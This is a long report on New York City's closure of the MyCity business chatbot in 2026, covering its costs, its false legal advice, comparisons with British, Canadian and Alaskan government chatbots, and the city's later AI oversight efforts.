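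Mamdani named no other specific saving that day. A reporter asked him about disbanding the Strategic Response Group, a police unit that handles protests and counterterrorism. She believed this would save more than $100 million, or 200 times his figure for the chatbot. He said he wanted to disband the unit, but not for budget reasons.

The chatbot was still running when The Markup published its article later that week. Visitors had to accept its limitations before using it, and the page displayed the instruction "ask an NYC government question only". It was offline by the following Wednesday, 4 February, so the city took at most a week to carry out the decision. Adams had kept the chatbot online for 21 months after the first reports of its errors.

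The notice that replaced the chatbot sent visitors to NYC.gov, which it described as "the primary online portal for residents, businesses, and visitors" (Wilkins, *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*). Adams had wanted MyCity to be that portal. The only reason the notice gave for the closure was that the beta test had ended. It did not mention the chatbot's wrong answers, so an employer who had read in 2024 that he could keep part of his workers' tips would not have learned from the notice that this was false.

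### Two different reasons

Mamdani said he closed the chatbot because it was "functionally unusable" and because it showed how the previous administration had spent money "while refusing to account for the actual costs" of its programs. Either criticism, of the chatbot's quality or of the administration's budgeting, could be true without the other.

Mamdani offered no evidence that the chatbot was unusable. Taken literally, the phrase goes further than the audit, which found the chatbot inconsistent but put its accuracy in August 2025 at no less than 84.8 percent. People were also asking it about 250 questions a week. The description is fairer if "unusable" means that an owner couldn't rely on an answer without looking up the law separately, as Andrew Rigie, the head of the restaurant trade group, complained in 2024.

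At a press conference about the budget, Mamdani presented the chatbot as a waste of money. He did not mention tips, cash, housing vouchers or any other subject on which it had given illegal advice. Those errors had made it notorious and, by Pekec's account, had brought it to his team's attention. They were also the strongest reason to close it, because a chatbot that tells landlords they may lock out tenants is dangerous even if it costs nothing to run.

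The second reason fits the rest of his speech less well than it seems to. Mamdani mainly accused Adams of budgeting too little for services the city had to provide. For example, Adams had set aside $860 million for cash assistance in the 2026 fiscal year, when current estimates were about $1.6 billion. But Mamdani objected to the city paying for the chatbot at all, and nobody has shown that Adams budgeted too little for it.

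The city never clearly explained what the chatbot cost. Fraser could not give reporters a figure at the launch. A year later, Brennan (2024) told the City Council in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City’s Public AI Infrastructure Projects* that the terms were unclear because the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not in the public record. Brennan works at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies.

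The chatbot was also a politically convenient example. Mamdani had promised savings without "austerity", and most cuts to a city budget take something away from residents or employees. This one took away a little-used, poorly regarded tool that his predecessor had promoted in person. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, published in July, called closing it "an easy move". That helps explain why he chose such a small item.

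### What half a million dollars meant

Mamdani said that the chatbot "was costing the administration around half a million dollars", but he didn't say over what period. He might have meant a year's running costs or everything the city had spent so far. The Markup noted that his figure was close to the nearly $600,000 the city had reportedly spent on building the chatbot's foundations, and wrote that the cost of maintaining the chatbot was unclear. Wilkins put the building cost at more than $600,000.

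The city published a clearer figure in May. The day after the press conference, Mamdani had signed an order requiring every agency to appoint a chief savings officer, and the NYC Mayor's Office of Management and Budget's *Savings Program* (2026) lists the savings these officers found. Under OTI, it lists "Cancellation of the MyCity Chatbot" as saving $250,000 in the 2026 fiscal year and $500,000 in each of the next four, or $2.25 million in total by the middle of 2030.

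Mamdani's figure of half a million dollars was therefore very probably the cost of running the chatbot for a year. The smaller amount for 2026, $250,000, supports this reading because it is half a year's cost, and the chatbot closed about five months before the end of the city's fiscal year on 30 June.

The money the city spent building the chatbot was a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision could recover it, so the budget office was right to leave it out. The $600,000 the city had already put into the chatbot was also not a reason to keep it. Only future costs and benefits mattered to the choice in January 2026.

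Past spending does matter in judging whether building the chatbot was a good idea. If it cost $500,000 a year to run from September 2023 until its closure, running it cost about $1.2 million, and the total including the foundations was about $1.8 million. These figures are rough because the city has not published the running costs for the earlier years. The chatbot used other models then, and Fraser said the price would vary with use.

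### How small the saving was

Half a million dollars would cover about 0.004% of the $12 billion gap. Mamdani said the chatbot was "not something that can bridge this kind of a gap", and that no amount of savings could do so without more money from the state and higher taxes on rich residents and profitable companies.

Some of the coverage left out this qualification. The Markup's subheading says that ending the chatbot "will help close a budget gap", which is true only in the sense that any saving, however small, would help. Wilkins wrote that Mamdani had attributed at least some of the gap to the chatbot. In the transcript, however, Mamdani called the chatbot an indication of how the city had spent money, and blamed the gap on underbudgeting and the state.

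The $12 billion gap covered fiscal years 2026 and 2027, so it is most fairly compared with the chatbot's savings over those two years, $750,000.

| Two-year total, fiscal years 2026 and 2027 | Amount | Chatbot's share |
|---|---|---|
| Budget gap announced in January | $12 billion | 1 part in 16,000 |
| Savings found by city agencies | $1.77 billion | 1 part in 2,360 |
| Savings found by OTI | $22.2 million | 1 part in 30 |

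The $12 billion gap was an early estimate. Two weeks after the press conference, a reporter told Mamdani that it rested on figures from November and left out Wall Street bonuses, according to a transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office (2026). Even if the gap had been half as large, the chatbot's savings would have covered only one part in 8,000 of it.

OTI expected to save more from Big Apple Connect, its free internet program for public housing ($2.7 million a year), and from eliminating 22 vacant jobs ($2.6 million a year) than from closing the chatbot. The savings listed for the chatbot include no job cuts, so the money was probably going to outside companies for software, hosting and support.

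At about 250 questions a week, the chatbot would have answered about 13,000 a year. Its $500,000 cost works out to about $38 per question, which is a lot for a reply the user still had to check.

Very little of the $38 per question can have paid for generating the answer, since companies typically charge cents or less for a reply of that length. Most of it must have been fixed costs, which the city would have paid however many people used the chatbot. With ten times as many questions, the cost would have fallen to about $4 per question. Mamdani's claim of waste is therefore stronger than the chatbot's tiny share of the budget suggests, but he did not mention that part of the waste came from low use.

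The $500,000 is also a planned reduction in OTI's budget, and nobody has yet checked it against what the agency spends. Some people who would have asked the chatbot will take up a 311 operator's time instead, although 250 questions a week is too few to make much difference. But the budget office's figure also leaves out what the chatbot's errors cost workers and tenants. If a waiter lost tips because his boss believed a wrong answer, that loss never appeared in the city's accounts, and the benefit of preventing similar losses won't appear there either.

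### The $100 million around it

The chatbot's foundations cost about 0.6 percent of the more than $100 million that the city had spent on the MyCity portal by October 2025. The rough estimate for the chatbot's whole life, $1.8 million, is less than 2 percent of that spending. The portal would have given Mamdani a far bigger example of careless spending.

Adams had promised during his campaign that city workers would build MyCity, according to Brennan. OTI then turned to contractors, and told the auditors it did so because it did not have enough staff. Fraser gave the City Council a similar explanation in March 2024, when the city had set aside $41 million for the portal, according to citymeetings.nyc (2024).

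Much of the money went through "delivery orders," which are hard for outsiders to follow. Agencies can place these orders under the city's long-term master agreements with large technology companies without holding a new competition. Groz found that the orders have no spending cap and that agencies often do not register them with the comptroller. By March 2025, eight companies had billed OTI more than $73 million for MyCity through such orders, and they hired other firms in turn. OTI chose nearly all the remaining contractors through noncompetitive awards of up to $1.5 million each for businesses owned by women or minorities.

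This helps explain why estimates of the cost differed so much. In September 2024, Brennan searched the city's public spending database and found more than 50 MyCity contracts worth over $10 million. Six months later, Groz counted more than $100 million in invoices, of which the city had paid nearly $70 million. Spending continued in between, but the total is unlikely to have grown tenfold in six months, so the search probably missed most of the delivery orders.

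OTI's annual figures for the portal were lower still. At a hearing in March 2025, officials gave its budget as $14 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $5.7 million for 2026, according to citymeetings.nyc's *MyCity portal funding for fiscal years 2025 and 2026* (2025). These amounts may cover only operating costs. The city can pay for building software from its capital budget, which is for long-lasting assets, and OTI's later request for about $81 million more was mostly for capital money. If the chatbot's $500,000 came out of the $5.7 million, it was about 9 percent of MyCity's operating budget that year, a much larger share than it had of the total.

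The NYC Comptroller's auditors called the portal "a poor return on investment". In one of their examples, OTI paid the company Innovative Business Concepts $2.5 million under contracts that required project plans, a roadmap and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these documents over many months, but OTI never produced evidence that the company had delivered them. OTI said it had expected only a scan of existing services and a high-level roadmap, but the contracts required more.

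The other example is the promised digital wallet for benefits. OTI told the auditors that it had studied the idea and found no case for spending public money on it. Yet it had included the wallet in its budget plans for 2025 and 2026. The wallet would have given Mamdani a better example of "refusing to account for the actual costs" than the chatbot did, though few New Yorkers had heard of it.

Adams's administration rejected this view of MyCity. In March 2025, his deputy press secretary, Amaris Cockfield, told Groz that the portal had helped 43,000 families gain eligibility for childcare and supported hundreds of thousands of job seekers. She called claims to the contrary "baseless". The auditors agreed that the childcare application was an improvement on the paper process it replaced, but they found that 46 percent of the applications submitted through it were ineligible.

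Neither Adams nor Fraser appears to have responded publicly to the chatbot's closure. Adams defended AI in general in a June 2026 video, saying "AI is not going away folks" and accusing affluent people on the far left of taking a "fear-driven" approach to it, according to City & State. He may have had Mamdani, a democratic socialist, in mind, but City & State quotes nothing from the video about the chatbot. The last detailed official defense of the tool is OTI's reply to the auditors in December 2025.

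### What happened to the rest of MyCity

Mamdani closed the chatbot but kept the portal. In the city's preliminary management report for 2026, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation still lists an online portal "for accessing all City services and benefits" among its goals. The only measure of progress it gives is the number of childcare applications people submit through MyCity. There were 69,856 in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 41,586 the year before. In the first four months of the 2026 fiscal year, before Mamdani took office, the number was about 15 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier.

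Those applications are a good reason to treat the portal and the chatbot differently. A business owner who lost the chatbot could go to the web pages it drew on. If the city had shut down all of MyCity, many parents would have had to go back to applying for childcare on paper.

OTI had told the auditors that it would welcome a review of MyCity in light of the new administration's priorities. The administration does not seem to have published such a review or said whether it will finish the one-stop shop that Adams promised. The May savings list includes only small cuts to related projects: about $110,000 a year from the Jobs NYC portal, which Adams had brought under MyCity, and a one-time $640,000 from an application for childcare providers, on which OTI had spent less than it expected.

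The city has meanwhile put money into NYC.gov, where it sent the chatbot's visitors. In the first three months of 2026, it approved a capital project to modernize the site's design and underlying technology and to meet new federal accessibility rules, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Spend for OTI's Capital Projects* (2026). Page views rose 22 percent after an earlier redesign.

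OTI also plans to build more of the city's software with its own employees and fewer consultants. The budget office expects this to save $1.3 million in the 2027 fiscal year and about $4.5 million the year after. The second figure is nine times the annual saving from closing the chatbot. In July, Mamdani also announced five teams of engineers, designers and other specialists within OTI. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Launches “Public Interest Technology (Pit) Crew”* (2026) records a reporter asking why the city was spending about $5.4 million a year to become more efficient. One year of that spending equals almost eleven years of savings from the chatbot.

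Mamdani answered with the first team's project, a website where people can report companies that make subscriptions hard to cancel. He said it would use about a fifth of the money and help enforce a rule that should save New Yorkers more than $160 million a year. Those savings would go to consumers, not the city's budget, and most would come from the rule itself rather than the website. But he was now judging a technology project by what it did for residents, which he had done with the chatbot only by calling it "unusable".

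The new teams also work on a smaller scale than MyCity did. Lisa Gelobter, who succeeded Fraser as chief technology officer, said each project must serve New Yorkers directly, address one of the mayor's priorities and have the support of the agency involved. Mamdani promised the first product by the fall, within months of the announcement.

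## Whether a repaired chatbot could have worked

Even in January 2026, the city could have closed the chatbot, repaired it offline and reopened it later. The British and Canadian governments were testing similar tools with the public around that time, and their results are the best guide to what New York could have achieved.

### Who needed it

A chatbot can reply to business owners at any hour and in many languages, at no charge to them. An owner may want to know a rule on a Sunday night, when offices are closed, and a quarter of New Yorkers are not proficient in English. More than 19,000 people had asked New York's chatbot a question by September 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc.

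Interest in the chatbot seems to have faded after its first year. It received at least about 365 questions a week that year, counting one per user. In the summer of 2025 it received about 250 a week, even though by then it also covered topics from the city's 311 service line. Journalists and curious visitors probably raised the earlier figure, so the number of business owners who gave up on it is unknown.

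One argument for closing the chatbot permanently is that the city's authority made its errors persuasive to people who could not spot them. Telling users to check the links was probably a weak remedy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. They did much better when its answer was right. Consulting AI tools was also associated with better results, but opening ordinary web pages made almost no difference. This suggests that links under wrong answers help few people, though it doesn't prove that reading web pages is useless, because participants chose how much to check and may have checked more when a question was hard.

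The same finding also weakens the case for replacing the chatbot with a search page. A trained person, who can ask follow-up questions, is a better replacement, but trained people get rules wrong too. Canadian government auditors placed 167 calls to the national tax agency between February and May 2025, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*. When they called about business taxes, they waited an average of 23 minutes to reach an agent, and the answers they got were accurate 54 percent of the time and complete 31 percent of the time. Only 17 percent of the answers about individual taxes were accurate.

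The auditors also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which had cost more than C$18 million. It got two right, while publicly available AI tools got five, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). CJME (2025), a Canadian radio station, reported that even Charlie scored higher than the staff did on personal taxes. Six questions are too few for a reliable ranking, and New York's 311 operators may be far better than Canadian tax agents, but nobody seems to have tested them the same way.

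### Britain's slower route

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, GOV.UK, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023, two months before New York's chatbot went online. Colleagues from across government tried to break the prototype in three phases of internal testing. GDS then let in a dozen users and later invited 1,000, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Nearly 70 percent of users found the answers useful. But GDS acknowledged in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that the answers fell short of the accuracy it expects of its website. It therefore kept the tool private, at a time when New York's chatbot was already open to everyone.

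Two larger pilots followed, the first aimed at people who run a business. More than 10,000 users asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76 percent at the first measurement to 90 percent, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS decided this was good enough, opened the tool to users of its phone app on 26 March 2026, and launched it officially on 14 May.

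GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for the website's own text, so many of the failures are answers that address only part of a question. But the chatbot answers only 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy rate covers only the questions it answered, about 79 in every 100 questions within its scope get a fully accurate reply.

Users asked the UK government's chatbot more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before its official launch, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The weekly volume was roughly eight times New York's, in a country with about eight times as many people, and GDS had not yet publicized the tool. New York's low usage may therefore have been ordinary for a chatbot of this kind.

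Outsiders soon found mistakes in the GOV.UK chatbot's answers. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, and the chatbot answered no. The giver may owe tax because the tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Based on a small sample, the group judged the chatbot to be less than 90 percent accurate on tax. The tax expert Dan Neidle reportedly found misleading answers on capital gains and childcare support, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

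The answer about the house is as bad as New York's answer about tips, and almost three years of testing did not prevent it. Careful testing therefore reduces harmful errors but does not eliminate them, and a city that reopened its chatbot would have had to accept that some owners would still get dangerous advice.

### Canada's trials

Canada's results are more encouraging for repair, because its tool ran on technology close to New York's. AI Answers, which answers questions about federal services, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's cloud. The public asked it 7,851 questions in three trials between June 2025 and January 2026. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reports accuracy rates of 94, 95 and 96.7 percent in the successive trials.

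Experts from government departments did most of the scoring, on samples of the questions. They checked 994 answers in the second trial. The size of the first sample is unclear because the office gives it as 800 questions in one place and as 13 percent of the total, about 230, in another. Officials were also judging their own tool, and the published results do not separate trivial errors from ones that could cost someone money. OTI's figures for New York do not separate them either, but the Canadians let the departments responsible for the rules check the answers and described what went wrong.

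Two features of the software would have suited New York. It downloads the relevant government page when someone asks a question, so once staff update the page with a new minimum wage, the next answer can use that figure. It also translates each question into English, answers it, and translates the answer back. In the second trial, 94 answers in 22 other languages scored about as well as those in English and French. That is only about four answers per language, but it supports the idea that a city chatbot could serve owners who struggle with English-language pages.

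Positive feedback fell from 88 percent in the first trial to 65 percent in the third, while measured accuracy rose. The office attributes the drop to harder topics, but feedback was still no better a guide to accuracy there than in New York.

The office planned a wider roll-out in 2026. Its trials are good evidence that New York could have made its chatbot much more reliable by having subject experts work on the answers, without waiting for a new generation of models.

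### Alaska's single subject

Alaska's courts built a chatbot, AVA, for a much smaller task. It deals only with probate, the process of passing on a dead person's property. The project was supposed to take three months and took more than fifteen. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that an early version, when asked where to get legal help, recommended the alumni network of the state's law school, but Alaska has none.

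The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because reviewing the answers took people too long. Even a perfect score on 16 randomly chosen questions would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 17 percent. Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, had wanted AVA to match the help that staff give, but said she was "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion". The courts lowered the goal and released AVA in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

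Under one setup, 20 questions to AVA cost about 11 cents. The main expense was people's time, which is the strongest practical reason for New York not to have run a chatbot. Britain and Canada can spread the cost of expert review over questions from a whole country. New York would have spread it over about 13,000 questions a year, unless a better chatbot had attracted many more users.

### What newer models can do

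The chatbot's record doesn't show how a model from late 2026 would answer the question about tips. The chatbot was still running on GPT-4o in 2025, and nobody has published a test of the newest models on New York's business rules. The studies published in 2026 also used models that are less capable than the newest ones, so a tool built today would probably make fewer errors than those studies found.

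Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models on questions about British public services without giving them official pages to consult. They gave each reply a combined score for how much of it the official answer supported and how much of the official answer it covered, with 1 being perfect. The models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87. ChatGPT 5.2 scored about 0.96 or better on half the questions but averaged 0.81, so a minority of its answers must have been very poor.

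The models also hardly ever declined to answer. When they had no examples to imitate, none declined more than 1.4 percent of questions. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that one model told carers they could get Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, only if the child had died. The Open Data Institute, which ran the study, found that pushing models to be brief made them less accurate.

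Official sources make a clear difference to a chatbot's accuracy. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that every model made fewer false references to laws and court decisions when it was given the text of the law. Canadian officials compared their own tool, AI Answers, with ChatGPT on a set of common questions. ChatGPT got about 56 percent right and AI Answers more than 90 percent, according to *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a video from CSPS, Canada's school for civil servants. The officials did not name the version of ChatGPT, and they had an interest in the result.

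A business owner who finds the city's chatbot gone may ask ChatGPT instead. Closing the chatbot ended the errors that the city paid for and put its name to, but it did nothing about errors from other companies' tools, which might be wrong more often than a well-built city chatbot would be.

But giving a chatbot sources does not by itself make its legal answers safe. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems that used retrieval to answer questions about the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support in 8 percent of its answers on the civil code and 20 percent of those on data protection. The worst system did so in nearly half of its answers. Half of the best system's flawed answers on data protection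 contained only one such claim, and an unsupported claim can still be true.

The search method made almost as much difference as the model. GPT-5's rate on data protection rose from 20 to 36 percent when it used a search that compares meanings instead of words. New York might have gained little from buying a better model if it had kept a poor search.

Das and colleagues also found that questions typical of legal experts generally produced fewer of these errors than questions typical of ordinary citizens. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) offers a likely reason: people without legal training build mistaken ideas about the law into their questions, and a model may answer as if those ideas were true. For example, an employer who asks what share of his workers' tips he may keep has assumed that he may keep some. A good test of a New York chatbot would have included many questions like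 that.

### Safer designs and what they cost

The simplest repair would have been for the software to show the best passage from a city page word for word, with a link, instead of having the model write an answer. An owner who asked about tips would have seen a passage on how to report them, rather than a false statement that the owner could keep them. By March 2025 the chatbot had moved partway toward this by sending users back to the site's pages.

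If a chatbot quotes city web pages, owners still have to work out whether a passage applies to their business, and the quotes are little use to someone who can't read English unless the city has translated the page. The chatbot also repeats anything that is wrong with the page. When Canadian departments reviewed the replies from AI Answers, they found outdated instructions and missing information on their own websites.

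Even so, stating the rule before the answer would help. When LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, GOV.UK Chat began with a confident no. Many people would have stopped reading there, before it suggested checking whether the person's income was above the threshold, which applies to all taxable income and not just the pension.

A chatbot can also refuse to answer when no source covers the question. GOV.UK Chat runs separate checks before and after the model writes, and it gives a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of a question, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Such checks would have prevented New York's reply about tips if they had detected that the payroll page did not cover who keeps them. This is harder than detecting that a search has found nothing, and GOV.UK Chat's answer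 about the house shows that such checks can fail.

When a chatbot declines to answer, people leave with nothing. A writer for Which?, a British consumer organization, asked GOV.UK Chat three times how to reduce inheritance tax and got no answer, though it handled a basic question about rental income fairly well. Some people who get no answer will turn to a general chatbot that almost never declines. Both the British and Canadian tools therefore ask a clarifying question when the user's question is ambiguous. New York's chatbot could have done this with the question about schedule changes. This only works if people reply, and the Canadians found that some users never scrolled down far enough to see the clarifying question.

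Whoever sets a chatbot's refusal rules also decides what the public can find out from it. The US federal government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including about the 2020 election. It soon stopped addressing certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A city could just as easily stop its chatbot from answering questions about an embarrassing subject, so it should publish the list of topics its chatbot will not discuss.

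Another option was to limit the chatbot to low-risk topics, such as opening hours, garbage collection and which office issues a permit, where a mistake usually wastes an afternoon. Questions about wages, tips, vouchers and evictions would have been answered with a fixed page written by a lawyer. This would have removed most of the errors that made the chatbot notorious, provided that the software recognized those topics however people phrased their questions. The chatbot had already gone outside its limits in 2024.

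The low-risk version would also have been much less valuable. Owners can find opening hours with an ordinary search, and the chatbot would have had to turn away the questions they would otherwise pay a lawyer to answer. Alaska's approach is different because its chatbot, AVA, covers probate, which is narrow but not low-risk. The courts keep transcripts of AVA's conversations and may let outside organizations audit them and publish a report, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*.

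The best design is probably to pass hard questions to staff, as Adams had promised at the launch. Staff can take responsibility for the answer, but the owner has to wait and may have to give up some privacy. In Canada, people must sign in to an account to chat with a live tax agent, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*. In Britain, GDS is still working on a handover to staff. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record, describes only one human check for the pilot, which is that users read the linked pages.

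Staff could also have used the chatbot to draft replies and checked each draft before sending it. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food benefits, cites a randomized trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, as long as the chatbots were accurate. An employee who answers the same question about tips every week is more likely to spot an error in a draft than a business owner who asks it once.

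New York could have afforded to have staff answer the questions because the chatbot had few users. Canadian tax agents spent an average of 17 minutes on each of the auditors' business calls. At that pace, answering all 250 of the chatbot's weekly questions would take about 71 hours, or two full-time jobs. This would quite possibly have cost less than the half a million dollars a year the chatbot cost. Two people could not cover nights and every language, but they could have answered the questions about tips, vouchers and lockouts by the next working day.

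## City AI tools and rules after the shutdown

The city government closed the chatbot but still uses AI in many other ways. New Yorkers can upload a photo to the 311 app, where Microsoft's AI products match it to a type of service request. The Department of Transportation is expanding a pilot program in which AI sensors analyze street traffic. When City & State surveyed such tools in July 2026, Mamdani's administration had not declared a general halt to the AI it inherited and was expanding some of it.

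### What the city kept

Errors by these two tools are fairly easy to catch. If the app mistakes a broken streetlight for a pothole, the person who sent the photo can see that it's wrong. If a sensor miscounts trucks, an engineer can count them in person. An employer who asked the chatbot about tips had no such easy way to check the answer, because he didn't know the rule.

Errors in other city tools could have more serious consequences. The Department of Environmental Protection acquired AI that helps verify photos and videos in complaints about idling cars and analyzes street-camera footage for possible muffler noise violations. An error in either use could contribute to a fine. An older algorithm uses geographic and demographic data to help decide which child welfare cases the city reviews. The police use facial recognition and ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system.

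The city also used large language models outside the chatbot. In 2025, at least one agency and four mayoral offices used ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails, thinking up interview questions and suggesting social media posts. An employee who reads a drafted email before sending it may catch an invented fact, whereas the chatbot's answers went directly to business owners.

City Hall spokesperson Jeremy Edwards told City & State that the administration would deploy AI "only where it demonstrably improves life for New Yorkers", and not at the expense of workers, the environment or civil rights. "Demonstrably" implies that evidence is needed, but Edwards did not say what kind or who would judge it. The dispute over the chatbot's accuracy shows why those details matter. In December 2025, OTI would surely have said that the chatbot met this standard, but the city's auditors, who had read the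 same weekly reports, would probably have disagreed.

City & State also asked City Hall and OTI whether they had identified any inappropriate uses of AI apart from the chatbot. Neither answered. Mamdani, who says he doesn't use ChatGPT or Claude, has said that the city is working on guidelines and that AI lets his administration do things it couldn't do before, but he didn't say which things. He has been more definite about schools, where a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI covers 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

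### Checks on a future chatbot

If the city launched another chatbot, the agency in charge would have to include it in the yearly reports on algorithmic tools. These reports are the source of much of what outsiders know about the old chatbot's model and vendors, but they did not protect anyone from its answers.

The reports also cover the previous year, so New Yorkers might not read about a chatbot launched in January 2027 until 2028. Agencies send their entries to OTI, which publishes them. For the MyCity chatbot, OTI was also the reporting agency.

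In 2025 the City Council passed a group of AI bills called the GUARD Act. One of them, sponsored by Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, requires an independent Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office is supposed to analyze the algorithmic tools agencies use, evaluate their risks, and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. A second bill, sponsored by Julie Menin, now the Council's speaker, requires the office to set mandatory privacy, fairness and transparency standards for these tools.

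Independent oversight would have made a difference to the chatbot. OTI ran it, reviewed its answers, calculated its accuracy and defended the result, and the first outsiders to test it thoroughly were journalists. A complaints process might also have helped. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, who found that the chatbot was telling landlords they could lock out tenants, could have reported the error to an office responsible for getting it corrected. But people can only report errors they recognize, and a waiter whose employer had followed the chatbot's advice would not have known that the chatbot was involved.

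The standards may fit the chatbot's failures less well. Its main fault was giving wrong answers about the law, and City & State does not list accuracy among the standards' three subjects. The chatbot did not do badly on privacy, since it was not linked to users' accounts, and it was fairly open about being an AI tool. The office could still address accuracy by considering it when evaluating a tool's risks, or by treating it as part of transparency and making agencies publish their error rates.

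The law required the city to create the office by June 2026, and OTI gave the same deadline in testimony to the Council in March. The budget passed that summer included $1.4 million for six new employees, almost three times the chatbot's annual cost. In July, City & State found no sign that the office existed, and City Hall and OTI would not give details of their progress on the GUARD Act.

Six people would have to choose carefully what to examine. They would do better to start with tools that can affect someone's income, home or family, and with those whose output no employee checks. The old chatbot was in both groups. If they gave equal time to every tool in the yearly reports, they might spend months on software that suggests social media posts.

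Gutiérrez, who had pressed OTI about the chatbot's errors in 2024, was nevertheless hopeful. She told City & State that the city was in a better position than under Adams, and that Lisa Gelobter, the new chief technology officer, seemed "genuinely excited about guardrails". She was also encouraged by her conversations with Rashida Richardson, a civil rights attorney who advises City Hall on technology and has researched AI's effects on civil rights. Gutiérrez remained skeptical of the tools themselves and said she didn't think the city had yet had a good example of AI being "unapologetically helpful".

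### The state audit

State auditors gave a less hopeful account a month later. In 2023, the year the chatbot went online, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli made recommendations on how the city should govern its use of AI. McDonough (2026) reported on 31 August, in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, that DiNapoli's follow-up found the city had only partly carried them out. The unfinished work included monitoring AI tools for accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive.

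This gap is the most relevant to the chatbot. An agency can list a tool, name its vendor and publish a privacy policy without ever finding out how often the tool is wrong. OTI reviewed the chatbot every week without a finished citywide procedure to follow.

Most of the delay happened under Adams, who was mayor for all but eight months between the chatbot's launch and the follow-up. Mamdani's team inherited Adams's AI Action Plan half-finished, and in July it was unclear whether they meant to finish it or write their own. But these explanations weaken with time, especially for the Office of Algorithmic Accountability, whose deadline fell in Mamdani's first year.

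### Building with city staff

In July, Mamdani announced the Public Interest Technology Crew, a group of in-house teams meant to make his administration less reliant on contractors like those that built MyCity. The teams are supposed to fix problems with city websites quickly and help city employees work faster, according to ABC7 New York's *Mamdani forms Public Interest Technology crews to improve government efficiency and affordability* (2026). Mamdani said at the launch that "every dead-end portal" makes it harder for New Yorkers to trust that their government is working for them.

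The crew delivered its first product, a portal for complaints about hard-to-cancel subscriptions, on time. People have been able to file these complaints through the City of New York's *Click to Cancel* page since 1 October, the date listed there for the new rule on these subscriptions. The crew built the portal in ten weeks, according to a city notice reposted in Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

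The new portal collects complaints about one kind of business practice for one department, while MyCity was supposed to join the records and applications of many agencies. Building the portal in ten weeks is impressive, given that MyCity was still missing most of its promised features after nearly four years, but a small team that can do that might still fail at a project like MyCity.

Using in-house staff would have clear advantages if the city ever tried another chatbot. The people who wrote the prompt and set up the search would still work for the city when something went wrong, so they could fix errors without the city ordering the work from a vendor, and they could tell a council member when the model had changed. But the city would almost certainly still rent the language model from a company, as it did from OpenAI through Microsoft, and its engineers would need lawyers to advise them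 on the law on tips, just as contractors would.

This limits how far the crew can satisfy some of Mamdani's supporters. Julie Swoope, who sits on the steering committee of the city's Democratic Socialists of America, told City & State that New Yorkers' dealings with technology should not go through "a for-profit company that is enriching tech oligarchs further". A complaint form written by city employees comes close to meeting that standard, but a chatbot running on a model rented from a company would not.

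### A rule for companies' chatbots

On 20 October 2026, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. According to Sundaram, the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies had hidden behind technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that he worried AI would make this worse. The city calls the problem a "doom loop", in which a customer keeps getting menus and replies that don't help.

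The rule would cover any company doing business in New York City, wherever it is based, if technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication in its customer service system. It would apply to old phone menus as well as AI chatbots.

A company would have to tell customers clearly at the start that they are not dealing with a person. Failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

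**Access to a person.** Under the rule, the city would presume that a company offering no way to reach a person is in violation unless the company shows otherwise. According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary by Markus Brinsa for Chatbots Behaving Badly, reaching a person should take a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", which puts the customer in line and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the line is unreasonably long, the company may instead state when staff are on duty, give a number to call, let the customer write by email, text, live chat or contact form, or take a message and promise a reply within a stated time.

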